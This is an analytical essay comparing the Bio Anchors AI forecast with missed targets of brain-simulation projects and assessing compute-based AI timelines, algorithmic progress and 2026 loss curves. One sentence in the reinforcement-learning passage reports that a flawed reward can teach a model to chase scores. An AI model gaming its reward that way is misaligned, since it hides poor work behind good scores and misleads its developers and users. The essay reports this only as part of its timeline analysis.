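Turning growth in effective compute into a date requires an estimate of how much compute transformative AI would need. In 2020 AI systems did so little useful work that it was difficult to extrapolate from their abilities, so Bio Anchors based its estimate on the brain. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor for a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's result. The other five anchors mainly widened the range of possible dates.

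How much the choice of anchor matters depends on the growth rate. The dates below assume constant growth from 10²³ FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Date at 2.5-fold growth a year | Date at 10.7-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

The dates for the anchors that require the least and the most compute are 32 years apart at the slower rate and 12 years apart at the faster rate. If growth had continued at 10.7-fold, even a forecaster who believed that AI had to repeat all of evolution would have expected transformative AI before 2040.

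Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each data point in training. Alexander confuses this with how long a person would need for a task that an AI can do. He thinks AI progress has already ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because systems became able to do tasks that take people seconds, and then hours, without becoming transformative. Developers train language models mostly by having them predict the next word, which has a horizon of about a second, and those models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That supports the possibility Cotra described, that skills learned over short horizons carry over to long ones.

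The computation behind today's systems also suggests that Cotra's central estimate was too high. At 10.7-fold growth, effective compute in 2026 is about 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, measured by 2020 methods. That falls between the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. It is 200,000 times less than the medium-horizon median, yet it has produced systems that write software and prove new theorems. These systems have not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so her estimate could still be correct. If transformative AI arrives much before 2031, it will have needed less computation than the medium-horizon anchor implies.

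Forecasters can now base the target on what AI already does instead of on biology, as Crox did. His estimate of 2 × 10³² FLOP assumes 2022 algorithms. It would be about 2 × 10³³ with 2020 algorithms, if algorithms improved threefold a year. That is only about fifteen times lower than Cotra's medium-horizon median. The agreement is weak evidence for her anchor, because Crox's figure depends on a guess about how much research AI could automate and on Davidson's assumptions about the remaining work.

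Without the brain as a reference, Cotra would have needed another reason to choose a target near 10³⁴ FLOP instead of 10³⁰ or 10³⁸. Either alternative would have moved her date by ten years at the growth rate she expected, or by about four years at the rate Alexander reports.

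## What the forecasts got wrong in common

The Bio Anchors forecast now looks too late, whereas most of the brain-building programmes promised too much too soon. The table scores the main forecasts on count, speed, detail, behaviour and date. A dash means the forecast set no target on that measure. Moravec and Kurzweil forecast computers rather than neurons, so the count column refers to computing power in their rows.

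| Case | Target | Due | Result | Count | Speed | Detail | Behaviour | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-Brain | A billion neurons and a robot kitten | 2001 | Room for 74.5 million neurons, mostly unfilled | Missed | Missed | – | Missed | Missed |
| Blue Brain | Human brain of detailed neurons | 2023 | 4 million neurons of rat cortex | Missed | – | Met for one region | Missed | Missed |
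| Human Brain Project | Models from rat to human, linked to robots | None | Research platform and brain atlases | Missed | – | Missed | Missed | – |
| IBM's projection | Human-scale cortex in near real time | 2019 | 137 trillion one-bit synapses in 2012, 1,542 times slower than real time | Nearly met | Missed | Missed | – | Count early, speed missed |
| SyNAPSE | 10¹⁴ synapses using 1 kilowatt | None | 16 billion synapses in 2017 | Missed | Met | Missed | Missed | – |
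| SpiNNaker | A billion neurons in real time | 2012 | A million cores in 2018, 77,169 neurons in real time in 2019 | Missed | Met at small scale | – | – | Missed |
| Intel, Pohoiki Springs | 100 million neurons | End of 2019 | 100 million in March 2020 | Met | – | – | – | Nearly met |
| Intel, Hala Point | Over a billion neurons | Late 2023 | 1.15 billion in early 2024 | Met | – | – | – | Nearly met |
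| Igarashi and colleagues | Human-scale model with realistic parameters | 2020s | 86 billion simple neurons | Met | – | Not yet | – | Open |
| OpenWorm | A worm that behaves like a real one | None | 302 identical neurons in a body without touch | Met | – | Not yet | Not yet | – |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second for $1,000 | Before 2030 | 38% of the target in 2025 | On course | – | – | Partly early | On course |
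| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | 2020 | 0.4% of the target in 2025 | Missed | – | – | Due 2029 | Missed |
| Oxford roadmap | Human emulation | Before 2050 | None yet | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Bio Anchors | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Now expected sooner | – | – | – | Open | Probably too late |

CAM-Brain, Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, SyNAPSE and OpenWorm all promised a system that would behave like an animal or a person, and none has delivered one. Intel, which promised only a number of neurons, did best. Six errors might explain these results, but each has exceptions.

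### Capacity described as a brain

In 2000 de Garis and colleagues described the CAM-Brain Machine's memory as "containing an artificial brain with up to 40 million neurons". "Up to" shows that the figure was a capacity, and the group had not yet connected even ten modules, but a reader could easily picture a finished brain.

Later machines also had far more capacity than anyone has used. The real-time cortical model ran on 0.6 percent of SpiNNaker's cores, and Intel's test of Hala Point used under three percent of its neurons. The supercomputer groups are an exception because they mostly did simulate the neurons they reported, though their networks performed few tasks or none.

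Filling a computer with a brain-sized network can still be good research. Colombo explains that engineers test a design by increasing its processors and workload at the same rate, then checking whether the running time stays constant. A large neural network is a demanding test of this kind, but it measures the computer. Colombo also cites a warning from Eliasmith, Spaun's designer, that building a larger system is seldom just a matter of adding more of the same parts, since researchers may not know which features matter until they try. A machine's capacity is therefore weak evidence of how a full network would perform on it.

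This error is more common in announcements than in technical papers. Even IBM and Intel, which published disclaimers, put the neuron count first.

### What teams gave up to reach the count

A team can reach a given neuron count sooner by using simpler neurons, fewer synapses or a slower simulation. Dividing the number of neurons by the slowdown gives a rough measure of scale that accounts for speed.

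| Simulation | Neurons | Slowdown | Neurons divided by slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 4.3 million | 23,000 |
| SpiNNaker, 2019 | 77,169 | 1 | 77,000 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 32 | 280,000 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 2,400 | 720,000 |
| Neurogrid, 2013 | 1 million | 1 | 1 million |
| IBM on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 1,542 | 340 million |
| Fudan | 86 billion | 65 | 1.3 billion |

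Izhikevich's network had over a million times as many neurons as the SpiNNaker model, but it ranks below that model when speed is taken into account. Neurogrid, a machine built by Kwabena Boahen and collaborators, had only a million neurons. According to Popular Science (2013), it ran as fast as a living brain on 5 watts, while Sequoia used 8 megawatts. By the measure in the table, Neurogrid simulated more than 4,000 times as many neurons per watt as Sequoia.

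Neuron count ignores how detailed each neuron is, so the mouse cortex simulation ranks low even though its neurons had branches and many types of channel. Each of IBM's synapses, by contrast, was a single bit. CAM-Brain also used simplified neurons, but it still fell short of a billion neurons.

Blue Brain is the main counterexample to this explanation. Markram refused to simplify his neurons, and his models fell 25,000-fold short of the promised count. The team that ran the cortical model on SpiNNaker kept real-time speed and dense connections, and its network was also small. Teams therefore traded neuron count against detail, connections or speed, and only some of them favoured the count. Nobody has yet combined the size of a mammal's brain with real-time speed and detailed neurons.

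Simplifying is legitimate if the forecast allowed it. IBM's projection for 2019 assumed synapses of adjustable strength, so one-bit synapses do not fully satisfy it. Intel did not promise a particular number of synapses per neuron, so Hala Point's low number does not break a promise.

### Data and design left for later

De Garis wrote in 1996 that "all the essential ingredients for brain building" would be available once he had plenty of memory, the cellular automata rules and fast processors. He expected the breakthrough within a year, or a few years at most. His list left out a specification of what each module should do, which proved harder to supply than the hardware.

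The Human Brain Project made a similar assumption about data. According to Haueis and Slaby, the project claimed in its planning documents that earlier research had already produced most of the data needed to understand the brain from genes to cognition. It therefore planned to collect only selected new data from mice and people and to fill the gaps with model predictions. Most neuroscientists thought the necessary data did not exist.

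Other critics thought that even complete data would not be enough. Colombo quotes the neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who argued in 2012 that adding every subcellular detail to a vast circuit would probably not reveal what the circuit computes. Olaf Sporns, who studies brain networks, thought Markram's project would succeed only if researchers first knew how neurons form the networks that produce the brain's activity.

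Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found the same gap in many AI forecasts. They called the argument "Moore's law hence AI", after the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. They distinguished progress by grind, which takes more work and money, from progress by insight, which takes a new idea. Managers can estimate from experience how long grind will take, but nobody has a good method for predicting when an insight will come. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem from 1859, and noted that mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem. A forecaster can use a hardware trend to date AI only by showing that no insight is missing.

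Armstrong and Sotala thought the Oxford roadmap was one of the few forecasts that made this case convincingly, because emulation might need only better scanning and faster computers. That argument has since weakened, because researchers have a wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans and ample computing power but still have not managed to emulate it.

Several forecasters recognized that sufficient hardware would not by itself produce an artificial brain. Modha wrote in 2009 that neuroscience had no recipe for wiring up a thinking system, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI to arrive nine years after the hardware became cheap. Sandberg and Bostrom listed scanning and scientific understanding as obstacles separate from hardware.

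The history of AI is the strongest counterexample. Moravec expected capable programs to follow once researchers had enough computing power, and they did, without a map of the brain. Cotra underestimated how fast the methods would improve. The error is therefore most serious in plans to copy a brain, which require particular facts about that brain, while engineers who want a useful program can use any method that works.

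### How far ahead the dates lay

If sponsors and audiences influence the dates that forecasters choose, those dates should fall near the end of a grant or a round number of years after the forecast. The table gives the time between each forecast and its target date.

| Forecast | Stated | Due | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Pohoiki Springs | July 2019 | End of 2019 | 0.5 |
| SpiNNaker's full machine | 2010 | 2012 | 2 |
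| Intel, Hala Point | October 2020 | Late 2023 | 3 |
| CAM-Brain | 1993, start of project | 2001 | 8 |
| Markram's talk | 2009 | 2019 | 10 |
| IBM's projection | 2009 | 2019 | 10 |
| Markram's chart | 2012 | 2023 | 11 |
| Kurzweil, $1,000 machine | 2005 | 2020 | 15 |
| Kurzweil, Turing test | 2005 | 2029 | 24 |
| Bio Anchors | 2020 | About 2050 | 30 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Before 2030 | Up to 32 |
| Oxford roadmap | 2008 | Before 2050 | Up to 42 |

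The leaders of brain-building projects chose dates 8 to 11 years ahead. CAM-Brain's date was also the last year of ATR's eight-year project. Markram's date, 2023, was the year the Human Brain Project ended, but he published it before the project had won its ten-year grant. IBM's date, 2019, had no link to a grant. The group had extended a trend in supercomputer speed by ten years, and a preference for round numbers explains that choice as well as funding pressure does.

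People who were not building a brain forecast much further ahead. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that 34 (36 percent) put it 16 to 25 years away. They discussed a popular explanation, that such a date makes the predictor's work seem important but comes too late to embarrass the predictor during their career. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test falls within this range, but the dates from Moravec, the roadmap and Bio Anchors are mostly beyond it.

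Armstrong and Sotala also reported that the predictions of experts and non-experts looked the same. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. A column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority had become a column for whether the predictor was an expert, so Moravec, Kurzweil and others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data.

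Some clustering remained when Armstrong sorted the predictions again, with 36 percent giving dates 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54 percent among researchers who work on general AI, 47 percent among futurists and 27 percent among other AI researchers. These groups are small, but their differences contradict the claim that expertise does not affect the dates people give, though they do not show which group was more accurate.

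AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data, with 65 predictions instead of 95. Predictions made before and after 2000 place AI about equally far in the future, which is consistent with the theory that AI always seems a few decades away. But most of them were made within twenty years of one another, so they would probably be somewhat similar anyway. The data don't support another popular theory, that people expect AI just before their own deaths, because the correlation between age and predicted waiting time is almost exactly zero.

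### Targets that changed

Several projects ended with a different goal from the one they announced. The Human Brain Project became a supplier of research tools. Blue Brain said it had completed its mission when it had algorithms for building brain models. DARPA's 2014 announcement left out the robot that was supposed to match a cat. SpiNNaker's team celebrated reaching a million cores but had not simulated a billion neurons.

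CAM-Brain's original target stayed in print while its engineers worked towards a much smaller one. In January 1999, Bioprocess Online still gave the long-term aim as a billion neurons by 2001, although a month earlier the group had put the machine's capacity at 37.7 million.

Projects and forecasters do not always change a target they are struggling to reach. OpenWorm still has both of its original goals after fifteen years, and Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029. Changing a target may also be right, because continuing with an impossible plan wastes money.

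Revising a goal becomes a problem when the final assessment covers only the new one. The European Commission's reviewers praised the Human Brain Project's platform in a summary that did not mention the plan to simulate every neuron. Cotra handled a revision better in 2022. She published her new median of 2040 next to the old one and explained the difference, so readers can still score her original forecast.

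Researchers have had a similar dispute over changing goals in construction projects. TransportXtra quotes Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui as arguing that costs rise because a project's scope changes between the first plan and completion. A road that gains two lanes costs more to build, so its first estimate may be an unfair standard. The scope of the brain projects, however, mostly shrank. Choosing a smaller goal makes the final result look better, but it does not explain why the project missed the larger one.

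### Hardware targets and brain targets

Teams came much closer to their targets for machines than to those for brains. Intel reached 100 million neurons less than three months after its deadline. Hala Point took roughly a tenth longer than the three years in its agreement. The CAM-Brain Machine took three years instead of one, and SpiNNaker took eight instead of two, but both worked. IBM quadrupled its target for neurons on a chip and met the new one.

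Teams that controlled their own hardware could still miss their targets when they needed technology that did not yet exist. The Human Brain Project never built its exascale computer, and SyNAPSE's contractors could not make the dense memristor arrays that its synapse target required. Moravec had no control over chip manufacturing, but his price forecast was good because the industry continued an existing trend.

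The missed targets tended to depend on unsolved scientific or technical problems. Building a human brain requires many discoveries that connecting 768 copies of a finished chip does not. But the easier targets also had shorter deadlines, and most came from organisations with long experience of chip design. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much each of these advantages mattered.

### Honest optimism and incentives

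The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* describes how people do this even when they know that similar tasks finished late. The usual explanation is that they think through the steps of the task in front of them (the inside view) and ignore the record of similar tasks (the outside view). CAM-Brain's kitten fits this pattern well. De Garis moved its date at least three times, and each new date was no more than about two years away.

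Psychologists have not settled why people misjudge how long tasks will take. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* argues that people may remember past tasks as shorter than they were. Correcting those memories is one of the few methods that have improved predictions. *Self-regulation of time* reports that studies disagree on whether people usually underestimate or overestimate the time they need. Much of this research concerns students and short tasks, so it is only suggestive about a ten-year research programme.

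*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined much larger projects. It covered 258 transport projects and found that planners had underestimated costs in nine cases out of ten, with no improvement in 70 years. The paper argued that honest mistakes should fall on both sides of the true cost and become smaller with experience, and that a whole profession was unlikely to stay innocently optimistic for so long. It concluded that planners often lied, because low estimates win approval and the penalties for being wrong are small.

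Flyvbjerg and his co-authors' best direct evidence came from interviews by Martin Wachs, in which planners and engineers said they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But the interviews covered a few American transit projects, and Flyvbjerg's team admitted that intent is hard to prove, since people who deceive a sponsor rarely say so.

Other researchers reject this account. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking 'fake news' in a post-truth era*, criticised the 2002 study's methods and its choice between error and lying as explanations. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, replied with a critique that warned against inconsistent starting points and data that leave out outliers. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era*, then argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy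 in transport also rests on flawed methods. The choice of starting point matters for brain forecasts too. CAM-Brain's target was eight years away counting from 1993, but only five counting from when de Garis published his calculation.

The two tests from the 2002 study are inconclusive for forecasts of artificial brains. The project leaders who needed money for a whole brain all gave dates that were too early. Outside forecasters erred in both directions, with Kurzweil too early on prices and Cotra probably too late. Incentives would produce this pattern, but so could the difference in subject, because the outsiders were mostly forecasting prices or AI, not copies of brains. Testing for learning over time would require many more projects than anyone has attempted.

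Flyvbjerg later took a more moderate position. In *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021), he describes long discussions with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had attributed the same overruns to optimism. They agreed that optimism and deliberate distortion both contribute, and that distortion matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. If they are right, a competition for €1 billion should produce more exaggeration than a blog post or a draft report.

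Flyvbjerg also describes how forecasts can be too optimistic without dishonesty. Sponsors who choose the projects that look best on paper will tend to choose those with the most overoptimistic estimates. Suppose ten scientists honestly estimate when they could simulate a brain, and the funder picks the one who gives the earliest date. That forecast will probably be too early.

Studies of science funding suggest that bold language helps applicants. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024) covers 11,535 medical applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Applications with a larger share of promotional words were more likely to win funding, with an odds ratio of about 1.5 at each funder (1 would mean no relationship). Applicants who requested the most money also used more of these words. Kellogg Insight reports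 a related analysis of 16,730 applications, in which replacing promotional words with neutral ones made the text less positive. Promotional words may help reviewers recognise good ideas, so their link with funding does not prove exaggeration.

Grant applications have also become more promotional. Wilcox, in *Major, Groundbreaking Increase in Hype in Grant Applications*, reports that 130 promotional adjectives were on average nearly 15 times as frequent in successful NIH applications in 2020 as in 1985. Serrano Velarde (2018) read proposals from 1975 to 2005 and found that applicants became much more concerned with guaranteeing success in the 1990s, as competition for grants increased. Gaillard, in *Promising Impact*, argues that funders encourage overpromising by requiring applicants to describe future benefits. CAM-Brain and the Human Brain Project both date from this more competitive period,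 but none of these studies tests whether promising an earlier completion date helps win funding. The Wilson Quarterly's *Great Expectations* (2010) summarizes a science writer's argument that scientists have an incentive to give unrealistic timelines, but does not measure the effect.

NASA's Apollo programme shows that a large project can resist these pressures. According to Flyvbjerg, its engineers first estimated a cost of $10 billion. NASA's leaders told the engineers that their estimate assumed everything would work, and the engineers raised it to $13 billion. The leaders then asked Congress for $20 billion, and the programme came in on budget. The leaders also insisted that the basic knowledge for a moon landing already existed. No one could truthfully have said the same about building a human brain, so a larger budget would have protected a brain project much less.

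The evidence rarely shows whether an individual forecaster was sincerely optimistic or was promoting a project. Markram became much more confident between 2006 and 2009, perhaps because his team had finished its first column, but he also had reason to want public support. His later phrase "vision statements" suggests that he held his public remarks to a looser standard than his grant milestones, but it doesn't show what he believed in 2009.

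De Garis openly sought publicity and funding, but his two incompatible schedules for a billion neurons look more like carelessness than a calculated pitch. He also stayed optimistic after his laboratory went bankrupt, which suggests he was sincere, although he was then seeking money for another machine.

Kurzweil is the clearest case of a forecaster who was too optimistic even though no sponsor's decision depended on his forecast. His date for a $1,000 machine was about 19 years too early. The simpler explanation, based on his detailed calculations, is that he expected the growth of computing power to keep speeding up, although a bold date may also help to sell a book. To settle the other cases, historians would need private estimates from the time, drafts of the proposals, or interviews like those Wachs conducted.

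### Limits of the sample

The first table has 14 rows, but they come from only about 11 independent groups. Markram led Blue Brain and founded the Human Brain Project, and Modha's group and Intel each appear twice. The Human Brain Project also paid for much of SpiNNaker. Kurzweil used Moravec's estimate of the retina in his calculation, so even the outside forecasts are not fully independent.

A list of well-known forecasts will exaggerate how optimistic the field was, because journalists write more often about a promised human brain than about a laboratory that plans a modest model and finishes it on time. AI Impacts found a similar effect among predictions of AI. People who volunteered a date in public tended to give one about a decade earlier than similar people gave in surveys, although about half of the surveys showed no clear difference.

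The six explanations also come from the same cases used to test them, so a good fit is easy to find. A fairer test would be to take every brain-modelling grant from one funder in a given year, record the promises before looking at the results, and then score every promise.

Behaviour is the hardest of the five measures to score because researchers have not agreed on a scale for it. The verdicts in the table were easy to reach only because most projects produced nothing close to what they had promised. Partial successes are harder to judge, as the dispute over Eon's "uploaded" fly showed.

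## What the record implies for AI timelines based on compute

The sample of brain projects and hardware forecasts is small, but it can test the reasoning behind a compute-based timeline. Such a timeline combines three claims. The supply claim is about how much compute a developer will have by a given year, and the requirement claim is about how much the capability needs. The sufficiency claim is that a developer with enough compute will produce the capability, at once or after a stated delay. A forecast can be right about one of these claims and badly wrong about another.

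### Which claim each case tested

| Case | Supply | Requirement | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM-Brain | Processor faster than forecast | Memory estimate too low | Failed: most modules had no target to evolve towards |
| Blue Brain | Exaflop machine two years late | At least 115 times too low for real time | Failed for the rat, whose computer already existed |
| IBM's 2009 projection | Exaflop machine three years late | About 25 times too low for real time | Not claimed |
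| OpenWorm | Ample from the start | Within reach of a laptop | Failed so far |
| Moravec, 1998 | On course | Unsettled | Partly supported, though he left out training |
| Bio Anchors | Algorithmic progress far too slow | Open, possibly too high | Supported so far |

Forecasts of compute supply have the best record, except for Kurzweil's price forecasts and Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. Estimates of how much compute is required erred in both directions. Engineers who planned to simulate a brain underestimated the work. Cotra may have overestimated the requirement, because AI developers can choose any method that works and keep looking for ones that need less compute.

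The worm is the cleanest test of whether computing power is enough, because the people simulating it never lacked any. The other brain projects lacked several things at once.

### Whether the brain projects' failures count against AI timelines

Hardware was not sufficient for Blue Brain and OpenWorm because a brain simulation also needs the right values for its parameters, such as the strength of each synapse, and someone has to measure or infer them from an animal. Most AI systems do not have this requirement. The failure of hardware-based promises of artificial brains since the 1990s therefore does not by itself show that compute-based AI timelines will also prove too early.

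Training sets a language model's billions of parameters, so nobody has to measure them. They start at random values. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Any set of values that predicts well will do. More hardware allows more adjustments, so compute replaces the measurements that delayed the simulators. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), written by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI methods as mostly ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data.

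CAM-Brain complicates this reply because a genetic algorithm found its parameters too. But people had to write a target for every module, while training on ordinary text provides a new target at every word. Automatic search therefore also needs plentiful feedback.

The sceptic's argument holds wherever more hardware does not bring more data, more feedback or better designs. The networks that predict a worm's neural activity would need recordings from thousands more worms to predict two minutes ahead, and more GPUs cannot supply those recordings. When a skill takes months to judge, feedback comes only a few times a year, which is why Cotra gave weight to long horizons.

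Feedback is also harder to supply in reinforcement learning, the training stage where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, because someone has to design the tasks and the scoring. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments, and a flawed reward in even one can teach a model to chase scores. This limit may loosen because companies can use AI to build more environments, but cheaper chips alone do not loosen it.

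The sceptic is largely right about whole-brain emulation. A forecast that a laboratory will copy a particular brain once computers are fast enough repeats the mistake of Markram's chart.

### Whether Bio Anchors' lateness means later forecasts are late too

Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because of the supply claim, since she expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did. Forecasters who have since adopted the faster rate have already corrected for this error, and moving their dates earlier again because of it would count the same evidence twice. Her error therefore doesn't support the conclusion some readers draw, that compute-based forecasts are too conservative and everyone should move their dates earlier.

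The method can err in either direction. Kurzweil also extrapolated computing power, and the dates he predicted for hardware were too early. Transformative AI has not arrived yet, so the size of Cotra's error can only be estimated.

A better reason to think current forecasts might be too late is that growth rates may still be rising. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around the time reasoning models appeared.

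Progress may have sped up further since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this well, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

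The main reason to expect current forecasts to be too early is that growth in spending on compute may slow. If it does so around 2030, as Crox expected, a forecast that assumes constant growth will overestimate the available compute from then on.

### How fast algorithms are improving

Cotra relied on one image-recognition test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,324 scores to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, so that a model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. Two models tested on different benchmarks can be compared through other models tested on both.

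They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope k measures how much a model gains from more compute when the training recipe stays the same. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each of which used one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. The term b measures the quality of the algorithms. Among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

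e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as in Alexander's account, and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, algorithms supply about 58 percent of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. Algorithms had already contributed more than hardware in the study Cotra used. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared a 44-fold gain from algorithms with an 11-fold gain from hardware over the same seven years.

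The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three LLaMA families separately imply yearly gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50 times. The formula also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure, 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute, and it includes improvements made after pretraining. The figure is a good measure of how quickly followers can catch up. A timeline for transformative AI depends on the rate at the frontier, where nobody has a stronger model to learn from, so the sixfold estimate suits it better.

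If some algorithms help only in large runs, the two parts of the supply claim also depend on each other, because a slowdown in physical compute would slow algorithmic progress too. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates scale dependence with invented numbers, in which one technique might save about a tenth of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson thinks this has little effect on his forecasts of self-accelerating AI research, because companies probably remeasure their progress every few months at close to current scale.

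### What the 2026 loss curves show

In late 2026 two companies published a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. This is a model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen, measured before reinforcement learning begins.

OpenAI released the losses of 13 models on its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

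The sevenfold figure depends partly on how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the fast rate is a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

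Anthropic's data support a smaller acceleration. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's loss curve, and 机器之心 lists the values. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. It then fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and to 0.225 with an unreleased model in November. The rate from April to November was about 0.04 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. The two companies use different test texts, so only the changes within each curve are comparable, but Anthropic's increase is still much smaller than a sevenfold increase across the field.

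Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. The figures below come from 机器之心. The capability scores are from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost identical losses, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored below both reasoning models. A forecaster who used loss instead of compute would still need separate evidence for the sufficiency claim.

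### Whether raw compute is still a good guide

Kaplan judged that recent growth in capabilities has come mostly from algorithmic progress, and that a model's loss is now a much better indicator of its abilities than its total training compute. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Cotra's price and spending assumptions imply about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest training run of 2025. Very capable models released in 2026 therefore needed less physical compute than she expected developers to have in 2025.

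The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute, and guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. In the same discussion, backslashN reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large second stage of training.

Companies are nevertheless buying far more compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100, working at 40 percent of its peak, about 7,900 years. At $26,000 per chip and four years of use per chip, the chips for that run would cost about $50 million. Even if servers, power and buildings tripled the cost, the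 run would use less than two percent of that quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, experiments, artificial training data and other models.

The size of the largest training run has become a poor guide to what a model can do, but a company's total compute still affects how quickly it finds better algorithms. This is why Kaplan can also call compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Bio Anchors extrapolated only the compute in a single run. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have a similar weakness, since both use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to identify frontier models.

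### Successor forecasts and the brain anchor

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group of Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, still uses effective compute in its forecasts but no longer bases the amount required on the brain. The group forecasts a milestone called Automated Coder, which *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the original version of the group's model uses METR's time horizons to set the effective compute required for that milestone.

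An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take people. METR hired programmers and timed them to get these measurements. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds, and GPT-5 could complete tasks that take them around three hours. Time horizon is different from Cotra's training horizon.

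Forecasters extend the trend in METR's horizons until the horizon is long enough for the milestone. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scale predicts these horizons well, and under their formula the horizon doubles about every four months. They projected a horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. They did this without estimating how much compute a brain uses.

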